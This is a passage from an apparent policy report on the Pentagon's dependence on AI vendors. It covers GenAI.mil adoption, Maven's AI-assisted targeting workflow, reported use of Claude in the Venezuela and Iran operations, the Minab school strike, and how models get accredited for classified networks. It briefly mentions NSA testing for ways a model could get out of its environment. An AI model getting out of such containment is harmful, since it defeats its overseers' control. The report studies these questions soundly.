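An order like this can produce a very large cumulative user count without changing how anyone works. A sergeant who logs in once to satisfy a commander counts the same as an analyst who spends all day on the platform. The order wasn't fully effective, though. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that he didn't feel forced to use the tool and wouldn't use it until someone explained which tasks it was for.

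The Pentagon also steered people to GenAI.mil by closing other tools. The Air Force shut down NIPRGPT on December 31, 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened, and told users to move to it or to other approved systems. It gave them no export tool, and they lost their chat histories. If all 700,000 NIPRGPT users had moved to GenAI.mil, they would have made up nearly two-thirds of the 1.1 million users reported in February. Nobody has published the overlap, so the share of GenAI.mil's early users who were new to AI at work is unknown.

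In June 2026 the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool covering more than 50,000 defense policy documents, onto GenAI.mil. The CDAO stopped supporting the old version on the day the new one opened. Anyone who wanted to look up a regulation with GAMECHANGER then had to use GenAI.mil, and may have been counted as a user of the platform. Stanley said the move would help GAMECHANGER reach new customers. A later version of the CDAO's announcement adds that the tool's data would go into Google's Gemini Enterprise first.

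These closures affect dependence as well as the count, because each one removes a tool staff could have fallen back on. In February, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* called GenAI.mil the only approved AI platform, but that was an overstatement, since the Army had decided to keep some access to its older models. An Army office with a second tool depends less on GenAI.mil than an Air Force office without one, even if both have the same number of GenAI.mil users.

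NIPRGPT had 700,000 users by the official count, yet the Air Force switched it off at three weeks' notice. In the memo announcing the shutdown, the Air Force acknowledged that GenAI.mil might not meet every need. The user count would have been a poor guide to how hard the tool was to give up. A replacement was already running, which made the decision easier.

### Figures that would show dependence

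The Pentagon could publish much better evidence of dependence from data it probably already has. It could start with retention, the share of one month's users who are still using the platform several months later. Suppose 100,000 people try GenAI.mil for the first time in a month while 90,000 regular users quit. The cumulative total rises by 100,000, but the number of people who might miss the platform rises by only 10,000. Retention figures would be most useful for offices that are free to use something else, since people ordered to use the tool may not need it.

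Figures by task would be more useful than user counts. An outsider would want to know how many of the budgets, contracts or reports to Congress now go through the platform, and whether the same staff could still produce them on time by hand. Michael has said that the department writes case studies of how people use the platform and shares them internally. Publishing these with dates, staffing and error rates would also be more useful than releasing another user count.

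The breakdown by vendor may be the most revealing number that the Pentagon has not released. Everyone on GenAI.mil used Gemini for nearly nine months before ChatGPT and Grok became available there. If a third of the work had moved to those two by October, Google's hold on users was weak. If almost none had moved, that could mean that switching was difficult or just that users were satisfied. Whether the heaviest users switch when a rival releases a clearly better model should show which explanation is right.

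An outage would test dependence directly. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claimed "100% uptime since launch" in February, so no outage had occurred in the first two months, but the Pentagon could create one. It might switch off Gemini in one headquarters for a week, leave the other two models running, and record which work was late or worse. That would help estimate how much losing one vendor would disrupt the work. Switching off the whole platform for a day would show how much work the staff can still do without AI, which is closer to what would happen if Congress forbade a use. Neither test would have exposed the Pentagon's reliance on Claude, which ran on classified networks outside these counts.

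A shortage of computing power could produce similar evidence without a planned test. Stanley said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because the department lacks the capacity to run it all. He wants to match the size of each model to its task to save computing power. If the shortage forces the CDAO to ration access, the offices that keep it will be those whose work officials think can't wait.

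## Use in targeting, intelligence analysis and planning

Maven has far fewer users than GenAI.mil. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000 in September 2026. That is about one for every 17 people who had tried GenAI.mil. But the military uses Maven for work that would be much harder to hand back to people, such as finding targets, planning strikes and tracking forces during a war.

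### From drone video to strike order

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery, produced Maven's computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for the licenses and managed the text-processing functions. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the CDAO to take over all of Maven and make it a program of record, with its own place in the budget plans.

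The data come from drone video, satellites, ground radar, intercepted signals and written reports, often in incompatible custom formats. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Palantir's software puts the sources on one map. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, search the video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A person then checks the label.

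DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration of the next steps by Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's head, in March. With a few clicks, the user turns the object into a "detection" and sends it into a workflow. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

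| Step | What does most of the work | What a language model can add |
|---|---|---|
| Combining data | Palantir's data-integration software | Summaries of written reports |
| Finding objects in imagery | Computer vision, with people checking the labels | Patterns across thousands of detections |
| Building a target list | Intelligence staff, databases and computer vision | Sorting and summarizing what is known about each target |
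| Choosing a weapon | A recommendation algorithm | Suggested courses of action |
| Ordering the strike | A person, through Maven's interface | None needed |
| Assessing damage | Imagery feeds and older assessment software | Summaries of incoming reports |
| Sharing intelligence with allies | Staff who apply the disclosure rules | A searchable library of those rules |

Users access the language model through Palantir's AIP. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe three main tools. One answers questions about documents that users upload, another provides assistants that can access the organization's data, and the third lets people who can't program build small functions that call a language model. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA, said that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. A model might detect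 that trucks gather at the same warehouse every Tuesday, but computer vision has to find the trucks first.

An anonymous NGA official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, Maven with a language model is 50 times as fast as the old methods, and removing the model would cut that speed by four-fifths. If the gains add, Maven is 15 times as fast, and removing the model would cut its speed by a third. Even if the official's figure is accurate, it doesn't establish how much the Pentagon depended on Claude. It also measures only speed, not whether the targets were the right ones.

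The language model's role is hardest to distinguish from that of the other software when Maven suggests what to do next. In 2023, Palantir illustrated features it was still planning with an imagined scenario in which an analyst asked an AI assistant about battlefield conditions and received proposed courses of action. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an AI agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Neither example establishes that a command used a language model this way in a war.

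Planning a whole campaign involves many more people than striking one vehicle. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out the process as Shashank Joshi of The Economist describes it:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools.
3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with the munitions available.
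4. A lawyer advises on the consequences of the strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff write the orders that tell units what to hit.

Maven speeds up at least some of these stages. Defense One considers Claude an add-on to Maven, partly because the software that combines data and assesses damage is older than any large language model. According to Joshi, Claude didn't recommend targets directly, but helped other modules and models work together. On this account, Maven would be more awkward to use without a language model but would still do its main jobs.

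Language models may also have a less visible role in writing Maven's own code. CSIS considers this possible, but neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed it. This would create a weaker kind of dependence, because finished code keeps running even if the model that wrote it is no longer available.

### How far Maven has spread

In May 2024 Palantir won a contract to bring Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users. It reached 100,000 in another 16 months, so the number doubled about every seven months, slightly slower than the six-month doubling Palantir has claimed.

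Much of this growth seems to have been voluntary. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing "because people like it". Maven's user count is therefore somewhat better evidence of usefulness than GenAI.mil's, which grew after Hegseth told the whole workforce to start using the platform.

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that all 11 combatant commands now use Maven. This is the outlet's own wording, not a quotation from an official, and it doesn't specify how much each command uses Maven. When DefenseScoop asked in August whether every command could get the latest technology through Maven, a Pentagon official didn't answer directly (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). Other sources told DefenseScoop that the department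 had disclosed little to show progress beyond "fragmented deployments".

In the spring, DefenseScoop asked all 11 commands whether making Maven a program of record might disrupt their use of it. Most declined to comment or referred the question to the Pentagon. Northern Command expected no disruption. Transportation Command called Maven one of several tools it uses, which suggests it would have alternatives.

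Stanley told a conference that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. In his March demonstration he put the number at eight or nine. He didn't list the systems on either occasion, and "replaced" could mean that they were shut down or only that their data now appears in Maven. In March he described combining data from several systems that decision-makers had to look at every day into one display. Staff could go back to the old systems, though slowly, if they still run behind that display, but not if the Pentagon has switched them off and let the people who knew them leave. A list of the systems with the date each one shut down would be far better evidence of dependence than the total.

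Maven has also spread beyond targeting. Stanley said it now covers logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data. The war with Iran had shown that planners needed a better view of their munitions stocks over 90 days. Each new use makes Palantir harder to replace, because a rival would have to rebuild the links between departments as well as the map. These uses add much less to dependence on any one language model, which would mostly summarize or query data that Palantir's software has already organized.

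The Marine Corps has gone further and made Maven compulsory for one routine task. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026), an order signed on June 22, moved situation reports to an application inside Maven from July 7. Units use these reports to tell higher headquarters what they are doing. Commanders had to activate their Maven licenses and have key staff do the same. Previously, units at each level wrote narrative reports by hand and merged the ones they received, which the Marine Corps said consumed valuable time.

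The order applies to the whole Corps, including the reserves. It names no backup channel for situation reports, though it leaves the detailed instructions to a later document. Units still send some other reports outside Maven. After-action reports go to the training command, and command chronologies, the official record of what a unit did, go to the Corps' historians as PDFs. The order is among the clearest public signs of dependence on Maven, but it is almost no evidence of dependence on a frontier vendor because it doesn't mention a language model.

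Broader Marine Corps licensing for the Maven Smart System took effect on October 1, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every command and organization in the Corps can now use the system.

Allies are also buying Maven. NATO has its own version, and Poland signed a contract with Palantir for the system in November 2026, as Adamowski reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). Each purchase adds to the kind of lock-in Farrell and Klemperer described, in which other buyers' choices make it harder to switch. Stanley said that allies often lack the resources, experience and scale of the United States. If so, they would also find it harder than the United States would to build a replacement.

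### Venezuela and Iran

Most public information about Claude's use in combat comes from unnamed sources. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January 2026. In February, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that US forces had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters repeated the claim in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

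*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the military used Claude during the raid itself, not just to prepare for it. Axios couldn't confirm what Claude did there. The military had earlier used Claude to analyze satellite imagery and intelligence, so Claude may have done similar work during the raid.

In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, an unnamed senior official said that after the raid, an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been involved, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic flatly denied this, saying it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. The same official conceded that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses. This admission didn't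 help the Pentagon's case, so it is more credible than most unnamed remarks.

Emil Michael, the under secretary, said in a podcast that Anthropic's question had made him wonder what would happen if the software went down or refused a request in "the next fight like this one" (summarized in Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). When he told Hegseth, the leadership realized that "we're potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". His account implies that Claude played some part in the raid, but he didn't say what it was.

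The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a memo that Michael wrote on March 2 to justify Anthropic's exclusion. Michael complained that during active military operations Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "in our warfighting systems". Although he was making a case against the company, he had little reason to invent the claim that its model was in those systems. The passage doesn't identify the operations or the model's task.

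The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, is the most senior officer to have spoken on the record about its use of AI. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that he said AI tools reduced work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that he did not name any system. In April he told reporters that his teams used AI "every single day", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

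Cooper's written account to Congress in May, however, mentions neither Maven nor AI. The *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) describes more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days, and its section on innovation is about cheap attack drones and defenses against enemy drones. Cooper may have left out Maven and AI for reasons of secrecy, but the omission still gives some reason to doubt the claim that AI ran the war. A former senior defense official also denied that claim to DefenseScoop.

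Michael is the only official who has said on the record what Claude itself was used for around the time of the war. He told CBS News that the department had relied on Claude to synthesize documents and make logistics and supply chains more efficient (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*).

The unnamed sources made larger claims. Two people told the Washington Post that planners across most of the military used Claude with Maven daily (The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints the opening of the story). Two people also said that before the war Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance, in a passage that the link blog skybrian-links quotes. The Wall Street Journal's list of Claude's tasks at Central Command included identifying targets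 and simulating battles, according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

The sentence about hundreds of targets describes two systems together, so it can't show what Claude contributed. Coordinates normally come from sensors, mapping software and existing databases. Claude may have helped rank the targets or summarized the intelligence on each one so that a person could rank them. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) attributes to senior officials the claim that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons. That claim is about Maven alone and could be true even if Claude did only administrative work.

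The first day of a war is a poor test of how much AI speeds up targeting, because staff have had weeks or months to prepare the list. Yet people often cite the pace of the bombing as proof of what AI can do. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. But Cooper described the attack as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If he was counting targets, planners managed about half as many 14 years before Project Maven, though the two figures may measure different things, such as targets per day and targets per planner. Over the whole 38 days, the average was about 355 strikes a day.

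### Infrastructure or a chatbot?

This evidence may mean that a model inside a command system becomes infrastructure that nobody can remove without stopping the work that depends on it. Michael acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, partly because it had sent engineers to work with users. Ticong cites an estimate that finding and deploying a replacement could take three months or longer. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work, since March 2025, so defense agencies had also had time to build habits around it.

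Lauren Kahn, a CSET researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, described a more modest role for Claude in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* in March 2026. She said the department used it more like a chatbot than like an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. It sat "on top" of existing software in tightly controlled parts of a classified network, and had no connection to "effectors", so it couldn't send commands to weapons. A source close to Palantir told the magazine that swapping one model for another was simple.

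Kahn's description fits the on-the-record evidence better than the most dramatic press accounts do, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon could easily do without Claude. Whether a model can fire a weapon, though very important for safety, has little bearing on dependence. If a planning cell has 20 people because a model reads the reports that 60 people used to read, the cell depends on the model even if the model only writes summaries.

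Kahn expected the change to be hardest on people with the most customized workflows, and she expected everyone to need to unlearn Claude's particular mistakes. She worried that staff would check the new model for Claude's errors and miss the new model's own. She also said that installing even Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". She seems to think the software was peripheral to the weapons but that some people had come to rely on it, a view fairly close to Michael's.

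According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it is undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The company therefore couldn't have switched Claude off during a raid, which qualifies Michael's fear that the software might go down. The model might still have refused a request, because it keeps the behavior it learned in training. The Pentagon would also have needed Anthropic for newer versions, so its dependence would have become a greater disadvantage over months, as rivals' models improved, rather than within minutes.

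What stopped when Claude was unavailable could show which of the two readings is right. If Maven's users could still find targets, match weapons and issue orders at nearly the usual pace, Kahn and Defense One are right about the model's role. If planning meetings slipped by a day because nobody had read the overnight reports, the model had become infrastructure that planning depended on.

### Working without Maven

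An agency can tolerate an outage if its staff still know another way to do the job. An assessor could judge this partly by checking whether the older procedures survive, whether staff train without the tool, and whether units can keep working when it is down.

Some tasks have no older procedure to return to. In 2022 an executive of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. If computer vision failed, most of that imagery would go unseen, as much of the drone footage did before Maven. Commanders managed without computer vision for years and could survive losing it, but they now plan on having it. Stanley said they used to wait hours for satellite images and now get them in minutes with the targets already marked.

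He also said that the most successful organizations have changed how they operate instead of automating what they did before. This makes Maven more valuable and harder to leave. An office that has automated a form can go back to filling it in by hand, but one that has merged its intelligence and operations staff around one screen no longer has its old structure to return to. Stanley doesn't seem to regard the old methods as a safety net, and he called "the way we've always done it" "the most risky course of action."

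The Pentagon's preference for renting software also increases its dependence on vendors. Stanley said he would rather pay for a license than own the software and worry about developing it. That is probably sensible for a product that changes every few weeks, but a command that does not own its software has less to fall back on if the license ends.

Training may have lagged behind use. Probasco said in the spring that Maven had no formalized training because it wasn't yet a program of record (DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026)). Program-of-record status prompts the services to revise doctrine, staffing, equipment and training, so the official manuals may well have described the older procedures long after many staff had stopped using them. If the next targeting manual teaches the steps only as they appear in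 Maven, that would be a sign of dependence, because officers who learn from it won't know how to do them any other way. This would take a few years to matter, since today's majors and colonels learned the job before Maven.

Another change to watch is whether commands start to run targeting itself on Maven, rather than using it only to see the battlefield and propose targets that staff then hand to people for review. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that these are "fundamentally different things" and that Palantir would be locked in "for a decade" if Maven became the platform that connects all the others. A separate review system gives a command at least one place where people must look at a target outside Maven, and the command loses that place if it moves the review into Maven.

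The bombing of a primary school in Minab on February 28 raises the question of whether such reviews can still keep up. The strike killed more than 100 children, according to AP (2026). The building had once belonged to a neighboring Iranian base, and Defense One reports that military intelligence apparently missed the fence that had separated them about a decade earlier. The outlet infers that Maven let staff produce targets faster than they could verify them. That is plausible but unproven, because an outdated database can also mislead people who work by hand, and the Pentagon had not formally released its findings more than 120 days after the strike. If the inference is right, the command had come to depend on a pace its checkers couldn't match, and returning to full manual checks would have meant hitting far fewer targets.

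Exercises should provide better evidence of dependence than wars, because the organizers can decide what to switch off. The exercises that the military has publicized mostly show what units can do with Maven. According to the Marine Corps, the I Marine Expeditionary Force used it in the 2025 Balikatan exercise and while recertifying as a headquarters for joint operations. Recertifying with Maven running shows that a headquarters can work with it, but evaluators would have to repeat part of the test without Maven to learn whether the headquarters depends on it.

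The 18th Airborne Corps' comparison with the Iraq war cell has the same gap, because it doesn't show how the same 20 people would do without Maven. They might handle a tenth of the targets, or half if they concentrated on the important ones. After runs with and without Maven, a third run with Maven but without its language model would separate reliance on Palantir from reliance on the model's vendor. Each run should record errors as well as speed, since tired staff may keep up the pace by checking less.

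In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders. Maven is now a core part of that effort. CSIS's summary of the report lists duplicated work, restrictive data rules and poor awareness of the lessons from experiments. The GAO also found that the department had no framework to guide the effort and wasn't tracking progress toward specific goals. These findings are about management rather than outages, but a department that doesn't collect the lessons of its own experiments may not know which of its units could work without Maven, even if some have tried.

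Marine Corps after-action reports offer one practical way to tell whether units depend on Maven. Active units must submit them within 30 days of a deployment or major exercise, and they still do so outside Maven. If Maven failed during an exercise, the report should record whether the staff had paper maps and a radio procedure ready or waited for the system to come back.

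## Security accreditation for classified networks

A command that loses its AI model can replace it quickly only if another model is already approved to run on the same network. Security officials may need months to approve one. The number of approved models therefore affects how dependent an agency is, and outsiders can partly work out that number from announcements.

### How a model gets onto a network

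Officials mostly approve the cloud service that runs a model, not the model alone. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides much of the military's computing, writes the rules and ranks services by Impact Level. *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, a guide by the company Knox Systems, lists four levels in the current edition of the rules, from December 2025. Level 2 is for the least sensitive data, levels 4 and 5 are for more sensitive but unclassified data, and level 6 is for data classified Secret. Level 5 also allows some data from national security systems, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*.

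DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024), a set of slides for cloud providers and their military customers, lays out the steps:

1. FedRAMP. The provider normally starts with this federal program, which vets cloud services for all agencies. An independent assessor tests the service, and an agency decides whether to authorize it.
2. Provisional authorization. A military organization sponsors the service and lends at least two people to review its security file alongside DISA staff. The provider fixes the problems they find. DISA's authorizing official then decides whether to approve the service at a particular Impact Level.
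3. Authorization to operate. The command or agency that wants the service has its own authorizing official, who decides whether the risk is acceptable for its particular system and data.
4. Connection. A separate DISA office decides whether that system may connect to the service.

The provider then submits vulnerability scans every month, goes through an assessment every year, and has 30 to 180 days to fix each flaw. A provisional authorization expires, and DISA can renew it only if someone in the military still needs the service.

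The need for a sponsor favors the incumbent vendor. A command happy with its model has little reason to lend two analysts so that a rival can compete. DISA also warns that reviewers with little experience of the process will prolong it.

A company needs its own clearance before it can support classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. At that pace, a company that applied on February 27, 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, would get its clearance in late August 2027. A vendor can reach classified networks faster through an integrator, which may already have an accredited environment where the model can run.

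It is less clear who tests each new version of a model. DISA's slides describe checks on the security of the cloud service, but no separate test for a new model. A new version could pass all these checks and still summarize intelligence reports worse than the old one. The CDAO or the command that uses the model would presumably have to catch that. The NSA's reviews of the most advanced models before their public release are not a step in accreditation. A June 2026 executive order had the agency set up these reviews, and developers take part voluntarily, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

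Outsiders can see little of the accreditation record. FedRAMP lists the services it covers in a public marketplace, but DISA keeps its catalog of provisional authorizations on a site that requires a military ID card, and the supporting evidence is in a database that requires a special certificate. The slides mention no public list of authorizations to operate, although these come closest to showing which models a command can actually use.

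Most public evidence for level 4 and above comes from press releases. Companies choose when to publish these and have little reason to announce that an approval has expired or came with restrictions.

### Approvals by vendor and level

Claude got onto a secret network through Palantir and Amazon. In November 2024, Palantir announced that customers could use Claude in its level 6 environment on Amazon's cloud. DISA had already accredited both companies at that level, so Anthropic didn't have to build its own secret environment.

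Claude's approval for unclassified military data came about seven months later. In June 2025 it received FedRAMP High, the program's top tier, and levels 4 and 5. The approval covered Claude in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and Anthropic listed two versions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku. Because Claude reached the secret network before it received these approvals, monitoring the lower levels would not have given early warning of its arrival there.

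OpenAI's models became available on classified networks through Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that its Azure OpenAI Service had been approved for use in its top-secret cloud under the intelligence agencies' own security directive. DefenseScoop reported that agencies could use GPT-4o there. In April, Microsoft (2025) announced that DISA had authorized the service for secret data about ten weeks earlier, in early February (Washington Technology, *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations*, 2025). ExecutiveBiz noted that the service was already authorized at FedRAMP High and Defense Department impact levels 2, 4 and 5.

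| Date | Vendor and route | Level | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic, through Palantir and Amazon | 6 (secret) | Claude became available in an accredited environment |
| January 2025 | OpenAI, through Microsoft | Top secret | Microsoft announced approval |
| February 2025 | OpenAI, through Microsoft | 6 | DISA authorized the service |
| By April 2025 | OpenAI, through Microsoft | 2, 4 and 5 | The service already had approval |
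| June 2025 | Anthropic, through Amazon | 4 and 5 | The government approved Claude in Bedrock |
| December 2025 | Google, on GenAI.mil | 5 | Gemini went live |
| May 1, 2026 | Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (for xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | 6 and "7" | The Pentagon announced agreements |
| August 31, 2026 | OpenAI and xAI, on GenAI.mil | 5 | ChatGPT and Grok went live |
| By September 2026 | OpenAI and xAI, in Maven | Classified | Users had both models |

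The May entry needs the most care. The Pentagon's first announcement named seven companies, and Oracle joined a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) treats the companies' AI as approved for both levels. The official release, the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, announces agreements and says that the companies "will provide resources" to deploy their products, but it doesn't mention a security authorization.

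Only three of the eight companies, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, are frontier vendors in the sense used here, so not all eight are substitutes for Claude. Emil Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Oracle probably belongs with them. He also said the group included open-source suppliers, presumably Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs.

"Impact Level 7" is also a loose term. Breaking Defense calls it semi-official shorthand for the most highly classified systems, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes it as covering highly restricted data. DISA's scale stops at level 6, so outsiders can't look up the requirements for level 7.

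A vendor's models may be running on the networks even if the vendor is not on such a list. Anthropic was not among the eight, but Breaking Defense mentioned reports that the NSA was using the company's unreleased Mythos model.

### How long Claude stood alone

The most useful accreditation measures are the number of approved substitutes at each classification level and how long any vendor was the only one approved. An agency with no approved substitute has to wait for security officials to approve one before it can start moving its work.

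By most accounts, Claude had no competition on the Pentagon's classified systems until early 2026. Federal News Network reports that Anthropic was the first AI company to deploy its models there. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that Anthropic had "until recently" provided the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Michael's admission that the department had relied on a single model is consistent with these reports.

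Microsoft says DISA authorized Azure OpenAI for secret data in February 2025. The claim is probably true. Microsoft was promoting its own product, but it named the agency, the classification level and the month, and its government customers could easily have checked these details. If so, another company's models could legally have run on a secret network a year before the dispute.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's models had DISA's approval but no command had taken the remaining steps to put them into a major system such as Maven. Claude ran in Palantir's environment on Amazon's cloud, while the approval for OpenAI's models covered Microsoft's cloud. To use OpenAI's models, Maven's managers would have had to connect Palantir's software to Microsoft's cloud and get the combined system authorized. They may also have thought the available OpenAI models weren't good enough. DefenseScoop's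 report on the top-secret cloud named GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024.

Claude's monopoly formally lasted about three months, from November 2024 to February 2025, but in practice it continued at least until late February 2026, when OpenAI made its own deal for classified work. The longer period, nearly 16 months, is the better guide to dependence because staff spent it building their work around Claude and no other model.

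GenAI.mil shows the same pattern on unclassified networks. Gemini was the only model its users could choose for the first 265 days, even though OpenAI's models in Azure and Claude in Bedrock both had level 5 approval when the platform opened on December 9, 2025. An office could have bought one of those services itself, but that would have required money and a separate authorization.

A count of substitutes should therefore cover the models that people can select in the system where they do the work. By that standard, GenAI.mil went from one vendor to three on August 31, and Maven went from one to at least two sometime between March and September. Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said the office planned to extend GenAI.mil to secret and higher networks. If it does, and lists the models available at each classification level, outsiders could count substitutes there without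 relying on vendors' announcements.

Even an accurate count has weaknesses. It treats a barely adequate model the same as one nearly as good as the incumbent. Approved versions can also be old. The June 2025 approval covered two Claude models that Anthropic had released by mid-2024, and by the time of the approval Anthropic was selling newer ones to the public. Models that reach users through one integrator can also all become unavailable together. If Palantir's environment lost its accreditation, Maven could lose ChatGPT and Grok on the same day.

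Every service needs a sponsor, so a level may have only one vendor because nobody asked for a second. A low count therefore does not prove that security rules kept rivals out. The Pentagon could have sponsored a rival in 2025 with a few reviewers' time and some engineering. Doing so after the break with Anthropic meant rushing during a war.

### From announcement to use

Announcements come much earlier than working products. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on February 9, 2026, and users got access to it on August 31, 203 days later. In June, an OpenAI official still expected it in "early July", according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

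Grok took longer. In December 2025, the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* set a target of "early 2026" for the first deployment. The department announced Grok's launch on the same day as ChatGPT's, more than eight months after the agreement.

OpenAI's product was delayed even though its models already had level 5 approval in Microsoft's cloud. That approval wasn't enough for the new product, which was a different service with its own environment and features. A former defense official who had worked on such tests called the preparation "arduous" in comments to Nextgov. Staff have to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask. DISA builds the environment while the NSA looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get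 out.

The bargaining model gives a rough idea of what such a wait could cost. In its example, each month of migration cost the agency 50, so a delay as long as ChatGPT's would cost about 330, before counting any lasting difference in quality. GenAI.mil's users avoided that loss because they had Gemini in the meantime, but an agency whose only vendor had just left would have no substitute while it waited.

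Seven months doesn't seem to be the shortest time technically possible, though. Michael told reporters on September 10 that all of Maven's work had moved off Claude "months ago", as Vincent reported. ChatGPT, one of the two replacements, therefore probably reached a classified system before it reached the unclassified GenAI.mil, although OpenAI had announced the GenAI.mil version first. Palantir's environment was already accredited, and the war with Iran gave officials a strong reason to hurry. GenAI.mil also needed more computing power because it had to serve far more people than Maven.

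The gap is harder to measure for the eight companies in the May agreements because the Pentagon gave no dates for when their products would become available. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some already had contracts while others were still settling the details. A count of substitutes based on the announcement would have risen from one vendor to eight companies overnight, even though several of them had no product available to users.

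An announcement of agreements with rival vendors may still help the agency negotiate, mainly over the next contract. A vendor that reads that three rivals have signed knows it could lose the work within a year, even if it can't lose it this month.

### Would faster approval weaken the barrier?

The Pentagon wants to speed up accreditation. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memo Hegseth issued in January 2026, lists authorizations to operate among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. Hegseth told the CDAO to get the newest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and to make that speed a main criterion for buying models. He also called for rapid reciprocity, meaning that one part of the department accepts an authorization that another part has granted. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any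 requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

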